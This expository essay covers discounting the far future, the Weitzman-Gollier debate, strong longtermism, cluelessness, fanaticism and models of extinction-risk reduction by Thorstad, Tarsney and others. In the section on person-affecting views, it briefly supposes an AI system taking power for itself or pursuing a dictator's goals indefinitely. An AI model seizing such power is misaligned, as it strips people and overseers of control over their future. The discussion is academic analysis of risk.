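Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, made the distinction precise by proving that someone who updates her beliefs correctly will keep to her plans if and only if her pure time preference discounts at a constant rate, whether the hazard rises, falls or stays the same. In one of his examples, some promises are always kept and the others never are. Someone who doubts a promise may take $100 today over $110 in a year, yet choose $110 in eleven years over $100 in ten. If the $100 would be paid in ten years, the promise is the kind that is always kept, so waiting another year for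 $110 adds no risk.

Halevy also applied the idea to a person's own death. The risk of dying rises with age, but someone who does not know how frail she is can take each year she survives as evidence that she is robust. If her beliefs about her frailty follow Sozou's exponential distribution, her expected risk falls only if it starts higher than the rate at which ageing raises it. Adult death rates double roughly every eight years, a rise of about 9% a year, so her yearly risk of death would have to start above 9%, which is true of few young adults. The argument is more convincing for doubtful promises, or for a civilisation of unknown fragility, than for ordinary mortality.

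Learning also doesn't explain why people put off unpleasant tasks. In *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, Dasgupta and Maskin discuss an example in which people choose in February between seven hours of work on a tax return on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. Most would pick the earlier date, but as April approaches they want to postpone. In Sozou's model they should become more determined to do it early, because the longer the task remains, the less likely it is ever to go away.

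A change of mind can still be rational for other reasons. Dasgupta and Maskin imagine a blackbird that can watch either a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush. Blackberries contain more calories but usually ripen later, and either fruit may ripen early. At first the bird does best to wait for the blackberries. With each day that passes without ripe fruit, the bird learns that an early meal is less likely. This lowers the expected value of the blackberries more, because they contain more calories, and at some point the bird does better to switch to the raspberries. To tell learning from impatience, one can ask whether the planner could have said in advance which evidence would change her mind.

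### Averaging over discount rates

Economists face a similar problem with interest rates, since nobody knows what capital will earn in two hundred years. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, argued that planners should average the discount factors, the weights that each possible rate gives to a later benefit, and not the rates themselves. If rate r₁ has probability p₁, rate r₂ has probability p₂, and so on, the average factor is

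A(t) = p₁ exp(−r₁t) + p₂ exp(−r₂t) + …

The effective rate at time t is the rate at which A(t) is falling. It equals an average of the possible rates, each weighted by its term in the sum. The terms with high rates shrink fastest, so eventually only the lowest rate matters.

If the yearly discount rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%, the single rate that gives the right weight is 4.0% for a benefit next year, 1.7% for one in 100 years and 1.2% for one in 400 years (Freeman and Groom, 2014, *Positively Gamma Discounting*). This rate falls steeply only when the possible rates are far apart. If they are 3% and 5%, which have the same average, the rate for a benefit in 400 years is still 3.2%.

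Weitzman also described a case much like the temporary danger. If the interest rate is certain to be high until some date and uncertain afterwards, the value of everything after that date shrinks by the same large factor. A planner comparing two events in the far future should still use a rate that falls towards the lowest possible rate. He conceded that if rates drift back very slowly to a common average, this result may hold for centuries but fail over millennia.

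In *Gamma Discounting*, Weitzman (2001) asked 2,160 economists for their opinions on the right discount rate. He found that even if each of them believed in a constant rate, the spread of their opinions made the effective rate decline significantly over longer horizons. Freeman and Groom calculated from the positive answers that it falls from 4% for next year to 2.4% for a century and 1.3% for 400 years.

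### Gollier's objection

The economist Christian Gollier showed that an equally natural calculation gives the opposite result. Suppose a project costs £1 now and pays out in 100 years, and the return on other investments is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. Weitzman's method converts the payout into today's money using the average discount factor, 0.184, so the project must pay at least £5.40. Gollier instead asked what the £1 would have grown to elsewhere. At 1% it becomes £2.72 and at 7% about £1,097, which averages £550, so the project must pay about a hundred times as much. The effective discount rate then rises with the time horizon towards the highest possible rate.

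Gollier and Weitzman (2009) jointly resolved the puzzle in *How Should the Distant Future Be Discounted When Discount Rates Are Uncertain?* by pointing out that both calculations leave out how much people need the money in each future. If capital earns 7% for a century, people will be far richer than if it earns 1%, so an extra pound will do them less good. Once the planner allows for this, both methods give the same rate, which declines towards the lowest possible value.

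In the simplest case, where η in the Ramsey formula is 1, losing £1,097 in the rich future hurts exactly as much as losing £2.72 in the poor one, and Weitzman's original £5.40 is correct. The general result assumes that the return on capital, once revealed, lasts for ever. If none of the uncertainty is permanent, the discount rate need not fall to the minimum.

Extinction risk does not raise this puzzle, because the average of the possible survival curves is the chance of survival. Sozou's result therefore follows from the rules of probability, while Weitzman's depends on a theory of future wealth.

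Gollier (2016), in *Gamma discounters are short-termist*, raised a further objection to governments that had adopted falling rates because of Weitzman's argument. He found that their plans are inconsistent over time and give too little weight to the future when shocks to growth persist. For example, the British schedule of early 2026 discounted the decade between years 40 and 50 at 3%, but officials who restarted the schedule thirty years later would discount that same decade at 3.5%. Surviving those thirty years would be evidence about a hazard, but would not by itself show that interest rates should be higher or lower.

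The short-termism arises because low interest rates tend to go with slow growth, and so with poorer people who need the benefit more. Gollier (2024), in *Discounting*, gives an example with a 90% chance that consumption grows by 2.33% a year for ever and a 10% chance that it shrinks by 1% a year. A certain $1,000 in a century is then worth $747 today, equivalent to a discount rate of 0.29%. Using average growth of 2% would give a rate of 4% and a value of about $18. Nearly all of the $747 comes from the unlikely case in which consumption shrinks.

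### Experts and charity evaluators

Freeman and Groom questioned what the spread of opinion in Weitzman's survey represents. If the economists disagreed about ethics, asking more of them would not resolve the disagreement, and averaging their answers may be reasonable. But if they were forecasting future interest rates, their errors should partly cancel, and a large survey should leave much less uncertainty than the spread suggests. Even if the whole survey contained no more information than twelve independent forecasts, the rate for 400 years would be 72% of the short-term rate, against 32% on Weitzman's method. Weitzman's method gives an estimated cost per tonne of carbon emissions three times as high as this alternative does.

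Estimates of extinction risk are forecasts too, so the same caution applies to averaging the estimates of experts who disagree. But these experts draw on much the same evidence, and humanity has never gone extinct, so their estimates can't be checked against past cases. Asking more experts would probably reduce the uncertainty less than it would for other forecasts.

The averaging argument also matters over a few decades. GiveWell, which recommends charities by estimated cost-effectiveness, used a 4% discount rate for gains in income. In a competition entry criticising GiveWell's methods, Delaney argued that it should average results over a range of plausible rates. The choice matters most for deworming, which treats children for parasitic worms and may raise their earnings as adults. GiveWell assumed that these gains begin after eight years and last for forty.

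On those assumptions, a gain of $1 a year is worth about $15.00 today at a discount rate of 4%, $23.80 at 2% and $10.00 at 6%. If 2% and 6% are equally likely, the average value is $16.90, about 12% more than at 4%, because lowering the rate by two points adds more value than raising it by two points removes. GiveWell did not discount deaths averted, so the change would improve the estimate for deworming more than the estimates for charities that mainly save lives.

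Gollier's objection is weak here if the discount rate represents how much richer the recipients will become. Their present income is roughly known and only its growth is uncertain, so averaging the present values is correct. Delaney defended using a range of rates, but not any particular range. Commenters replied that GiveWell has limited staff and must choose which improvements to make, and that a more complicated model is more likely to contain errors.

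## The case for judging acts by their effects over thousands of years

A planner who has no pure time preference and thinks extinction risk may be low gives real weight to people living thousands of years from now. According to strong longtermism, that weight is decisive in the most important cases, so the best present choices in those cases are the ones with the best effects on the far future.

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, make the standard argument. By the far future they mean everything after some surprisingly distant date, such as a hundred years from now. The important cases they have in mind are a society or a donor deciding how to spend money that could go to any cause, and a person choosing a career. Their argument has four premises:

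1. A person's welfare counts equally whenever that person lives.
2. The expected number of future people is vast.
3. Some present acts predictably change how the far future goes.
4. The expected far-future benefits of those acts greatly exceed the near-term benefits that the same money could buy.

If the premises are true, any option in these decisions that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does most of its good there.

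On this view, saving a life this year is still a large benefit, but other uses of the money would do far more good. The 2019 draft of the paper contained the blunter advice that we could often ignore effects in "the first 100 (or even 1000) years" except to break ties. *Eigenism* (2026) criticises this passage for alienating people from the present.

Greaves and MacAskill accept that even a modest positive rate of pure time preference would defeat their argument.

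### How many people may come later

Greaves and MacAskill take their population scenarios from Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold*. If humanity stays on Earth for a million years, roughly the lifespan of a mammal species, and 10 billion people live in each century, another 100 trillion (10¹⁴) people will live. If humanity spreads through the Solar System, the figure is 10²⁷, and if it spreads across the Milky Way, it is 10³⁶. Conscious computer programs, if they are possible, could raise the total to 10⁴⁵.

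The expected number of future people is the average of these figures, weighted by probability, so the largest scenarios dominate it. A 50% chance that nobody comes after us only halves the average, while a 0.01% chance that humanity fills the Milky Way adds 10³² people to it. Greaves and MacAskill use 10²⁴ as their main estimate. To avoid relying on remote possibilities, they repeat their calculations with 10¹⁸ and again with 10¹⁴, an estimate that leaves out both space settlement and digital minds.

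Even an estimate of 10¹⁴ future people depends on extinction risk being very low or becoming so. If the risk stayed at 0.1% a year, humanity would last another 1,000 years on average, and the expected number of future people would be about 10¹¹, a thousand times fewer.

### What $100 can do

An act today will matter in a million years only if its effects last that long. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, compare the world to a golf ball on a windy green. The wind keeps moving the ball, so a small push soon stops making a difference unless it sends the ball into a hole. Extinction is such a hole, because humanity would almost certainly not evolve again. Survival is also fairly stable, so lowering the risk of extinction now could make a difference for a very long time.

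In one worked example, Greaves and MacAskill put the chance that a pandemic wipes out humanity in the next hundred years at about 1 in 22,000, and assume that spending $250 billion on health systems would cut that chance by a hundredth. Each $100 then lowers the risk of extinction by about 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁶. If 10²⁴ people are yet to live, that saves roughly 200 million lives in expectation. The same $100 spent on bednets against malaria saves about 0.025 lives, at about $4,000 per life.

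The table gives the expected number of lives that $100 saves in their main examples, for each estimate of the future population.

| Use of $100 | 10²⁴ people | 10¹⁸ people | 10¹⁴ people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preventing pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making advanced AI safer | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bednets, near-term effects only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

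All three long-term projects beat bednets on the two larger estimates. On the smallest, only AI safety does, and the evidence for it is the weakest of the three. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and that $1 billion would prevent one in a hundred such catastrophes. They say no hard quantitative evidence exists for such figures. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that longtermists increasingly rely on AI risk, so doubts about that risk strengthen the case for spending on poverty or global health instead.

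The asteroid figures also depend heavily on the assumptions. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley cite an estimate that a $20 billion deflection system would halve a one-in-a-million risk of extinction. If 10¹⁴ people are still to come, that is $400 per life. For the same population, the asteroid search in the table costs over $3 million per life, mainly because that figure is based on a much smaller chance of a collision and only a 1% chance that a collision would kill everyone.

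### Astronomical waste

An older argument for the importance of the far future starts from what humanity loses by delaying space settlement. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) considers the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains ours. If each of its 10¹³ stars could support 10 billion people, humanity would lose 10²³ potential lives for every century it delayed settling them, or more than ten trillion per second.

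This seems to be a reason to develop technology as fast as possible, but Bostrom concluded that safety matters much more. A delay removes a small part of a very long future, while extinction removes all of it. If a settled supercluster would support people for a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1% of the total, the same expected loss as one extra percentage point of extinction risk. A ten-year delay would lose only a hundred-millionth of the total, so it is worth accepting for any reduction in risk greater than one in 100 million.

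Bostrom's conclusion extends to any existential risk, meaning a risk of extinction or of another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. But it assumes an impersonal view. For someone who cares only about existing people, he estimated, sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive. That would be a huge disaster, but one comparable to poverty or disease. Faster technological progress would also matter more on this view, since existing people might die before the technology that could save them arrives, a point Bostrom developed further in 2026.

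### If creating happy people has no value

Many people doubt that it is good to create a happy person, as opposed to making an existing person happy. If they are right, extinction does not wrong the people who would otherwise have existed, and most of the value in the asteroid and pandemic calculations disappears. Some also think we have reason to avoid creating miserable people but no reason to create happy ones, which could make extinction look like an improvement.

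Greaves and MacAskill reply that we may be able to affect how well future people live as well as how many there are. They imagine a dictator who uses advanced AI to crush all opposition and then hands power to an AI system that will pursue his goals indefinitely. They also consider an AI that takes power for itself. In either case, a large population might exist for millions of years and be much worse off than under a better regime. Someone who sees no value in creating happy people can still want whoever exists to have a good life.

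This reply works only on some person-affecting views. Different people would be born under the dictator than under a democracy, so preventing the dictatorship would not make any particular person in the year 5000 better off. A "wide" person-affecting view avoids this problem by matching people in one future with people in the other and comparing their welfare. On a "narrow" view, we cannot compare futures with different people in them, and Greaves and MacAskill reject such views for that reason. The reply also fails if only people who already exist count, unless some of them live for thousands of years.

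The argument can work without assuming that creating happy people is good, but it then depends heavily on AI or some other technology setting the conditions of life for a very long time. That prediction is more speculative than the claim that extinction is permanent.

### Cluelessness

Even someone who cares equally about all future people may not know how to help them. Driving to the shops can delay another driver, which can change when a couple conceives and therefore who is born. These differences multiply over centuries, so the trip may eventually cause or prevent the birth of a tyrant. Philosophers use the term "cluelessness" for our inability to tell whether an act's total effects are good or bad.

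Hilary Greaves argued in *Cluelessness* (2016) that our ignorance of long-run effects is not much of a problem for trivial choices. We have no more reason to think that going to the shops will lead to the birth of a tyrant than that staying at home will, so the possibilities plausibly cancel out in expectation. She used the term "complex cluelessness" for harder cases, where we have real reasons on both sides and no good way to weigh them. For example, bednets save children's lives, which may affect the size of the population. A larger population might produce more inventions, or it might strain resources and governments. These effects could be far larger than the immediate benefit, and we have no reason to expect them to cancel out exactly.

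Andreas Mogensen developed the problem in *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021). With evidence this poor, a donor might reasonably use a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose her gift is expected to save a million lives under the most optimistic probabilities in her range and to cause a million deaths under the most pessimistic. Under a rule called maximality, she may choose any option unless another has a higher expected value on every probability in the range. She may therefore give the money or keep it, and the few lives the gift saves this year are too small a part of the total to change that. Taking the far future seriously could leave her with very little guidance.

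Greaves and MacAskill answer that AI safety research differs from a trip to the shops because its purpose is to make AI safer. They think it is too pessimistic to suppose the research is as likely to backfire as to succeed. They also doubt that any reasonable range would include probabilities so low that $100 of AI safety work saves only 0.001 lives, though they are less sure of this than they would be about a single best estimate. But Mogensen's problem arises if the range includes probabilities on which the work does harm overall, for example by making developers confident enough to move faster. They need to show that no reasonable range includes such probabilities, which is harder than showing that success is more likely than failure.

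We may also be overlooking what matters most. Greaves and MacAskill imagine a longtermist in the Middle Ages who supports the violent spread of Christianity and never thinks of promoting science. They reply that a decision can be rational given what a person knows and still turn out badly. That is a fair defence of his rationality, but it gives us little confidence in the results of acting as he did.

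The record of forecasting is discouraging too. *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, a 2023 paper by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, cites evidence that the accuracy of experts' political predictions falls towards chance within about five years, though it stays somewhat above it. Tarsney knows of no data on the accuracy of forecasts more than a century ahead. But preventing extinction requires less foresight than most long-term projects, because one can know that extinction in 2050 would leave no people in the year 3000 without predicting that year's politics.

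### Effects that later events erase

An act can achieve its aim and still make no lasting difference. Suppose a campaigner prevents a nuclear war that would have killed everyone, and an asteroid kills everyone 5,000 years later. From then on, the world is the same as it would have been without the campaign. Friedman, Woodworth and Lonsberry use a similar example to explain Tarsney's model of how long such benefits last. Tarsney calls the asteroid an "exogenous nullifying event", meaning an unrelated later event that erases the effect of an earlier act. A good event can also do this. If humanity died out but another intelligent species evolved, the world would again contain a civilisation, whether or not anyone had prevented the war.

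Let p be the amount by which an act raises the chance that civilisation exists at the start of the far future, which Tarsney places 1,000 years from now. Let r be the yearly chance of an erasing event after that, and V(t) the value of civilisation in year t, counting from the same date. The expected benefit is then the sum over all later years of

p × exp(−rt) × V(t)

The chance of an erasing event works like a hazard rate, except that it also counts good events. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses a similar "epistemic discount rate" for the chance that the world changes too much for us to foresee the effects of present policies.

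Thornley's *Summary* of Tarsney's paper compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health work in poor countries would produce about 10,000 extra years of healthy life. Research on preventing pandemics would slightly raise the chance that humanity survives. Tarsney deliberately sets this increase, p, very low, at 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, or 1 in 50 trillion. He assumes that everyone on Earth working on survival for 1,000 years would improve humanity's chances by one percentage point, and credits the $1 million with a share of that gain equal to the share of the labour it would buy.

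In one version of the model, humanity stays on Earth and stops growing, so V is constant and the expected benefit is about pV/r. Tarsney's figures imply that V is about six billion years of healthy life per calendar year, so the research adds an expected 0.00012 healthy years for each year its effect lasts. To match 10,000 healthy years, the effect must last about 83 million years on average, so r must be below about 0.000000012 a year. Tarsney thinks an Earth-bound civilisation would probably face more risk than that.

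In the other version, humanity spreads to other stars in all directions, so its value eventually grows with the cube of time. The research then does more good than the health work if r is below about 0.000135 a year (an average wait of 7,400 years). This threshold is towards the high end of the values Tarsney finds plausible, so longtermism does well on this version. As long as settlement provides most of the value, halving r makes the expected benefit about sixteen times as large, because the sum of t³ × exp(−rt) over time is 6/r⁴.

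The thresholds also depend on how cautious the other assumptions are. If the research lowers extinction risk by 1 in 10 billion, and a later Earth-bound civilisation supports a hundred times as much value as today's, r need only be below 0.006. David Thorstad objects to longtermism on the grounds that high extinction risk makes survival worth less, because later dangers would probably end humanity anyway.

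Friedman, Woodworth and Lonsberry objected in 2022 that Tarsney's model starts counting erasing events only after year 1,000. Someone who doubts that we can influence the world fifty years from now will not accept an estimate of our influence in a thousand. Tarsney's p, which is very small, is meant to allow for everything that could go wrong before then. But he bases it on an assumption about what all of humanity could achieve in a millennium, and there is no evidence to check that assumption against.

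Uncertainty about r and about space travel strengthens the longtermist's case, for the same reason that uncertainty about the hazard rate raises the chance of a long future. In Thornley's example, a planner thinks there is only a one-in-a-thousand chance that humanity will settle the stars. If she also gives small probabilities to a very low r and to stars that each support 10²⁵ lives at a time, the pandemic research has over 100 billion times the expected value of the health work. Nearly all of the research's expected value comes from outcomes she thinks are extremely unlikely.

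### Tiny chances of vast value

Critics call a decision rule fanatical if a large enough prize can always outweigh a guaranteed benefit, however small the chance of winning it. Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between saving a thousand lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a million lives on average, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand will die. Most of us think it is permissible to save the thousand. Greaves and MacAskill regard this as one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail.

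They point out, however, that avoiding fanaticism is hard without accepting something equally strange. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas (2020) imagine a series of gambles that starts with a certain benefit. Each gamble has a very slightly lower chance of success than the one before and a far bigger prize. If every step is an improvement, the last gamble, with almost no chance of success, is better than the certain benefit. Anyone who rejects that conclusion must either say that at some step no prize, however big, could make up for the slight fall in probability, or give up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

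Greaves and MacAskill also deny that the probabilities are always tiny. On their figures, $1 billion of AI safety work has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. People wear seat belts on a 500-mile drive to reduce a roughly 1 in 1 million risk of death, and nobody considers this fanatical. But a donor who gives $10,000 has only a 1 in 10 billion chance of preventing a catastrophe, and Greaves and MacAskill concede that the worry about fanaticism is more serious in that case.

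But if 100,000 such donors each ignored their own chance because it was too small, together they would withhold $1 billion that would be worth spending. This is a reason not to judge each gift in isolation, but it does not help if even the combined chance is tiny. Tarsney has proposed a theory of when people may ignore small probabilities, and he considers cases like his $1 million example borderline.

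### What is best and what we ought to do

Greaves and MacAskill distinguish the claim that long-term projects have the best expected effects from the claim that we ought to carry them out. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the second, because morality may not always require us to do what is best. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley give the example of a child whose football has landed in a shallow pond. Fetching it might do more good than keeping your clothes dry, but you may reasonably refuse, whereas you must wade in if the child is drowning.

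They argue that long-term projects are more like saving the drowning child, because the benefits are enormous and the personal cost is small. This is most plausible for a donor who has already decided how much to give and only has to choose where. The argument applies only to acts that break no serious moral prohibition, so it does not justify committing serious wrongs for the sake of the future.

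One objection is that reducing the risk to each person by a tiny amount does not add up to a duty, even when the number of people is vast. Greaves and MacAskill reply that people often have a duty to do things like vote or cut their carbon emissions, which also give each other person only a tiny expected benefit. They admit that these examples differ from their own case in an important way, because a voter does not have to pass up a chance to save identified people who will otherwise die.

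### How many decisions the argument would govern

Even if the argument is sound, it may apply to few of the choices that people make. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) distinguish two versions of the view. Minimal longtermism holds that it is extremely important for the far future that philanthropists, some policymakers and talented people choosing careers direct significantly more resources to existential risks from technology. Expansive longtermism holds that there are many different ways to improve the far future, that effects on the far future dominate nearly every decision, and that this would remain true even if the world spent far more on improving it. They think the usual argument supports only the minimal version.

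A transport minister choosing between two bus routes cannot legally give the budget to AI safety instead, and someone choosing breakfast cannot choose to negotiate a nuclear treaty. An expansive longtermist might reply that a better breakfast improves a person's work, which affects economic growth and so perhaps the whole future. Greaves and Tarsney find this suggestive but inconclusive. The effect on the future may be so weak that the taste of the breakfast matters more, and it is unclear whether faster growth would make humanity safer.

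They are also doubtful about most other long-term projects. Attempts to improve moral values or political institutions have to compete with thousands of years of similar efforts, and there is no clear reason why their effects should last. They see more promise in space settlement and in investing money for later philanthropists to spend.

How much to spend on the future depends on how quickly extra spending becomes less useful. Greaves and Tarsney assume, as an illustration, that each time spending on a goal doubles, the value of an extra dollar halves. In their example, the world currently spends about 0.001% of its income on existential risk. If an extra dollar there does ten times as much good as a dollar given to someone living on $500 a year, spending should rise to just under 0.25% of world income. If it does 10,000 times as much good, spending should rise to about 71%, which would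 leave each person about $3,600 a year to live on. Greaves and Tarsney report that some longtermists put the ratio at ten or less and others at 10,000 or more.

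## What preventing extinction is worth under short and long horizons

When the danger of extinction is greater, there is more risk to prevent. But humanity may also not last long even if it survives the present danger, so prevention saves a shorter future. Prevention becomes more worthwhile as the danger grows only if the increase in preventable risk outweighs the loss of future.

### The paradox of doom

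In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner argue that acknowledging the risk of extinction weakens the incentive to reduce it. The danger makes people more impatient, and preventing extinction costs money now but brings most of its benefits later, so prevention appeals to them less. A society that lets the danger grow can then become less willing to pay to reduce it, which lets the danger grow further.

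Growiec and Prettner allow one exception. People who are convinced that a measure will reduce the risk can approve it and lower their estimate of the danger, which makes them more patient again. This exception covers most of the cases that matter, since nobody would fund a measure against extinction without expecting it to work. The paradox applies more strongly to projects that don't change the risk of extinction, such as flood barriers, and to preventive measures that take a long time to develop. If a defence against asteroids would take fifty years to build, then at a yearly extinction risk of 0.1% humanity has a 95% chance of surviving long enough to use it, but at 1.1% the chance is only 58%.

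The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the government minister Andrew Leigh, offers an explanation for why governments spend so little on prevention. A country that pays for safer laboratories bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with every other country, and the future people who would gain most cannot vote or contribute. This explanation fits better than the paradox, which is also meant to help explain the low spending. Growiec and Prettner themselves observe that governments mostly behave as if the risk were zero, and a risk that people ignore can't make them impatient.

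### Thorstad's simple model

David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that people who think extinction is likely should often value prevention less than optimists do. He starts from a model by the philosopher Toby Ord, in which every century of human life has the same value, v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

V = v(1 − r)/r

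At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries like this one. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Suppose we cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave the risk in later centuries unchanged. Humanity's chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Survival is worth v for this century plus V for everything afterwards, which adds up to v/r. The gain is therefore

f × r × v/r = f × v

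Reducing this century's extinction risk by a given fraction is worth the same however large the risk is. Halving a 20% risk and halving a 2% risk are both worth half a century, and removing this century's risk altogether is worth one century at most. Thorstad gives the example of an act that removes a trillionth of the risk. With 10 billion people alive throughout the century, that is worth about one extra year of life for one person, so lifting a few people out of poverty could easily do more good.

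Halving a 20% risk is probably harder than halving a 2% risk, so it may seem fairer to compare equal reductions in percentage points. That comparison is even worse for the pessimist. Taking one point off the risk is worth a twentieth of a century if the risk is 20%, and half a century if it is 2%.

Pessimists can also suppose that later centuries will be more valuable than this one, perhaps because more people will be alive. This raises the value of prevention, but by far more for optimists than for pessimists. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times the value of the present century when the risk is 20%, and nearly 50,000 times when it is 0.2%.

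### Three ways to halve the risk

The effect of danger on the value of prevention depends on how long the danger lasts and how long the remedy works. The table compares three cases, in which each year that humanity survives is worth one unit.

| What we halve | Smaller danger | Gain in units | Greater danger | Gain in units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The yearly risk, for ever | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% | 100 |
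| The yearly risk, for one year only | 0.1% | 0.5 | 1% | 0.5 |
| A one-off danger, followed by 0.1% a year | 2% | 10 | 20% | 100 |

In the first case, halving the yearly risk doubles the average wait until extinction, from 1,000 years to 2,000 or from 100 years to 200. The second case is Thorstad's simple model with years in place of centuries. When the yearly risk is 0.1%, halving it for this year raises our chance of surviving the year by 0.05 percentage points, and survival is worth 1,000 units. When the risk is 1%, halving it raises that chance by ten times as much, but survival is worth only 100 units, so the benefit is the same. In the third case, survival is worth about 1,000 units whatever the size of the one-off danger, so removing ten times as much danger does ten times as much good.

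Someone who thinks preventing extinction is overwhelmingly important because extinction is likely must also believe that the danger will pass, as in the third case. Her critic's objection holds only if the danger continues, so that later risks would soon destroy whatever we saved.

The first case also offers large gains, but only if someone can lower the risk permanently. Thorstad doubts that any institution we create today will still protect humanity millions of years from now. If the risk is 20% per century, even a measure that cut it by a tenth in every future century would be worth only five-ninths of a century.

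### How long the danger would have to last

The belief that the danger will pass is the time of perils hypothesis. Thorstad extends his model to cover it by supposing that the risk is r in each of the next N centuries and much lower after that. If V(safe) is the value of the future once the danger has passed, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f gains approximately

f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × V(safe)

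If the risk of extinction is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, the value falls to 2.8 centuries, and if it lasts fifty, to 0.1, the same as in the simple model. The later risk matters as much as the length of the dangerous period. If the later risk is 1% per century instead of 0.1%, the cut is worth only 1.6 centuries, even with a two-century dangerous period.

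By this formula, prevention becomes more valuable as r rises to 1/N and less valuable as r rises further. If the danger lasts five centuries, the turning point is a risk of 20% per century. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of the coming weekend with someone who has the same daily chance for a whole year. The first person should spend heavily on staying alive. The second will almost certainly die whatever she does, and might as well enjoy the time she has.

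A donor's best choice can depend on whether the hypothesis is true. Ord puts the risk that an engineered pandemic causes an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 3%, and the total risk from all sources at one in six. Suppose that every such catastrophe means extinction, that 10 billion people live in each century, and that $250 billion would remove a hundredth of the pandemic risk, as Greaves and MacAskill assumed. If the total risk stays at one in six per century forever, saving a life this way costs about $14,000, compared with $4,000 for bednets. If the risk stays at one in six per century for two centuries and then falls to 0.1% per century, saving a life costs about $100.

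### Whether the danger will pass

The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that civilisations become dangerous to themselves when their power grows faster than their wisdom, and that those whose wisdom catches up become fairly safe. Ord likewise hopes that humanity will mature and become more patient and united. Thorstad replies that neither explains how such changes would reduce the risk enough. India and China each contain more than 15% of the world's population, so if either went from caring only about its own people to caring about everyone on Earth equally, the number of people it cared about would rise less than sevenfold.

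Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, which are very unlikely to strike two planets in quick succession. But Ord estimates the total natural risk over the next century at only about 1 in 10,000. Most of the one-in-six overall risk he estimates comes from AI and engineered pandemics, and a hostile AI or a group able to kill everyone on Earth could probably reach Mars too. Settlements might eventually be far enough apart to give people time to prepare, but not for many thousands of years.

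The most developed argument comes from economics. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, treat safety as a luxury that people buy more of as they grow richer. Extra consumption becomes less valuable to them, while their future becomes more valuable and so more worth protecting. In the model, technology at level A allows consumption of up to A. Society chooses to consume a share x of that and gives up the rest for the sake of safety. The yearly risk is proportional to

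A^α × x^β

Better technology therefore raises the risk if x stays the same. A poor society accepts this because it badly needs the consumption. A rich one lowers x, and if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough, the risk rises for a time and then falls towards zero. Humanity can survive indefinitely only if the risk keeps falling in this way, because any fixed yearly risk eventually ends in extinction.

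The result depends partly on the assumption that β is larger than α. Under this assumption, the risk would fall if consumption stayed constant while technology advanced, because giving up consumption would reduce the danger faster than technology added to it. The assumption is plausible for some risks, such as those that better vaccines or disease monitoring can control, but less obviously true of a technology that one careless group could use to kill everyone.

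Thorstad criticised an earlier version of the model, in which consumption rather than technology drove the risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the new version avoids that criticism because technology now raises the risk directly. Thorstad also objected that the model assumes a planner who chooses the best policy, and this objection still applies. Wealth gives people a reason to buy more protection, but it does not make governments cooperate, since each country would prefer others to pay for safety.

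Stopping technological progress would not make humanity safe, because the world would still face today's nuclear and biological dangers indefinitely. In the later version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically above zero and may be high. The conclusion could differ if the danger comes mainly from developing new technologies, as in a series of risky experiments, rather than from living with them. Stopping would then avoid the later experiments, while doing them faster might not reduce the risk.

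Thorstad leaves open the argument that a very capable AI might end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every other risk. He says the questions this raises are too difficult to settle in a paper. This omission is significant because many people who expect the danger to be brief expect AI to end it, either by making civilisation safe or by destroying it.

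None of these arguments shows that the danger will pass soon, but even a small chance that it will can make prevention much more valuable. Suppose a planner thinks there is a 10% chance that a risk of extinction of 20% per century will last two centuries and then fall to 0.1%, and a 90% chance that it will never fall. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 1.7 centuries to her, compared with 0.1 if she were certain that the risk would never fall. Her doubt that the danger will pass still lowers the value of prevention, and may lower it enough that another project would do more good.

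### Counting only people now alive

Much of this dispute doesn't matter if the people we want to save are already alive. A 20% risk per century is about 0.2% a year, which reduces the expected remaining life of someone with forty years left by less than two years. She therefore gains nearly as much from surviving this decade if the danger continues as she would if it ended.

Shulman and Thornley use this kind of reasoning in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* to argue that the American government should spend far more on prevention. They consider catastrophes that would kill at least five billion people. They calculate a total risk of about 17% over the next hundred years, or 1.85% per decade, from Ord's figures for that period (AI 10%, full-scale nuclear war 5%, engineered diseases 3%). An average American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years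 is then about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

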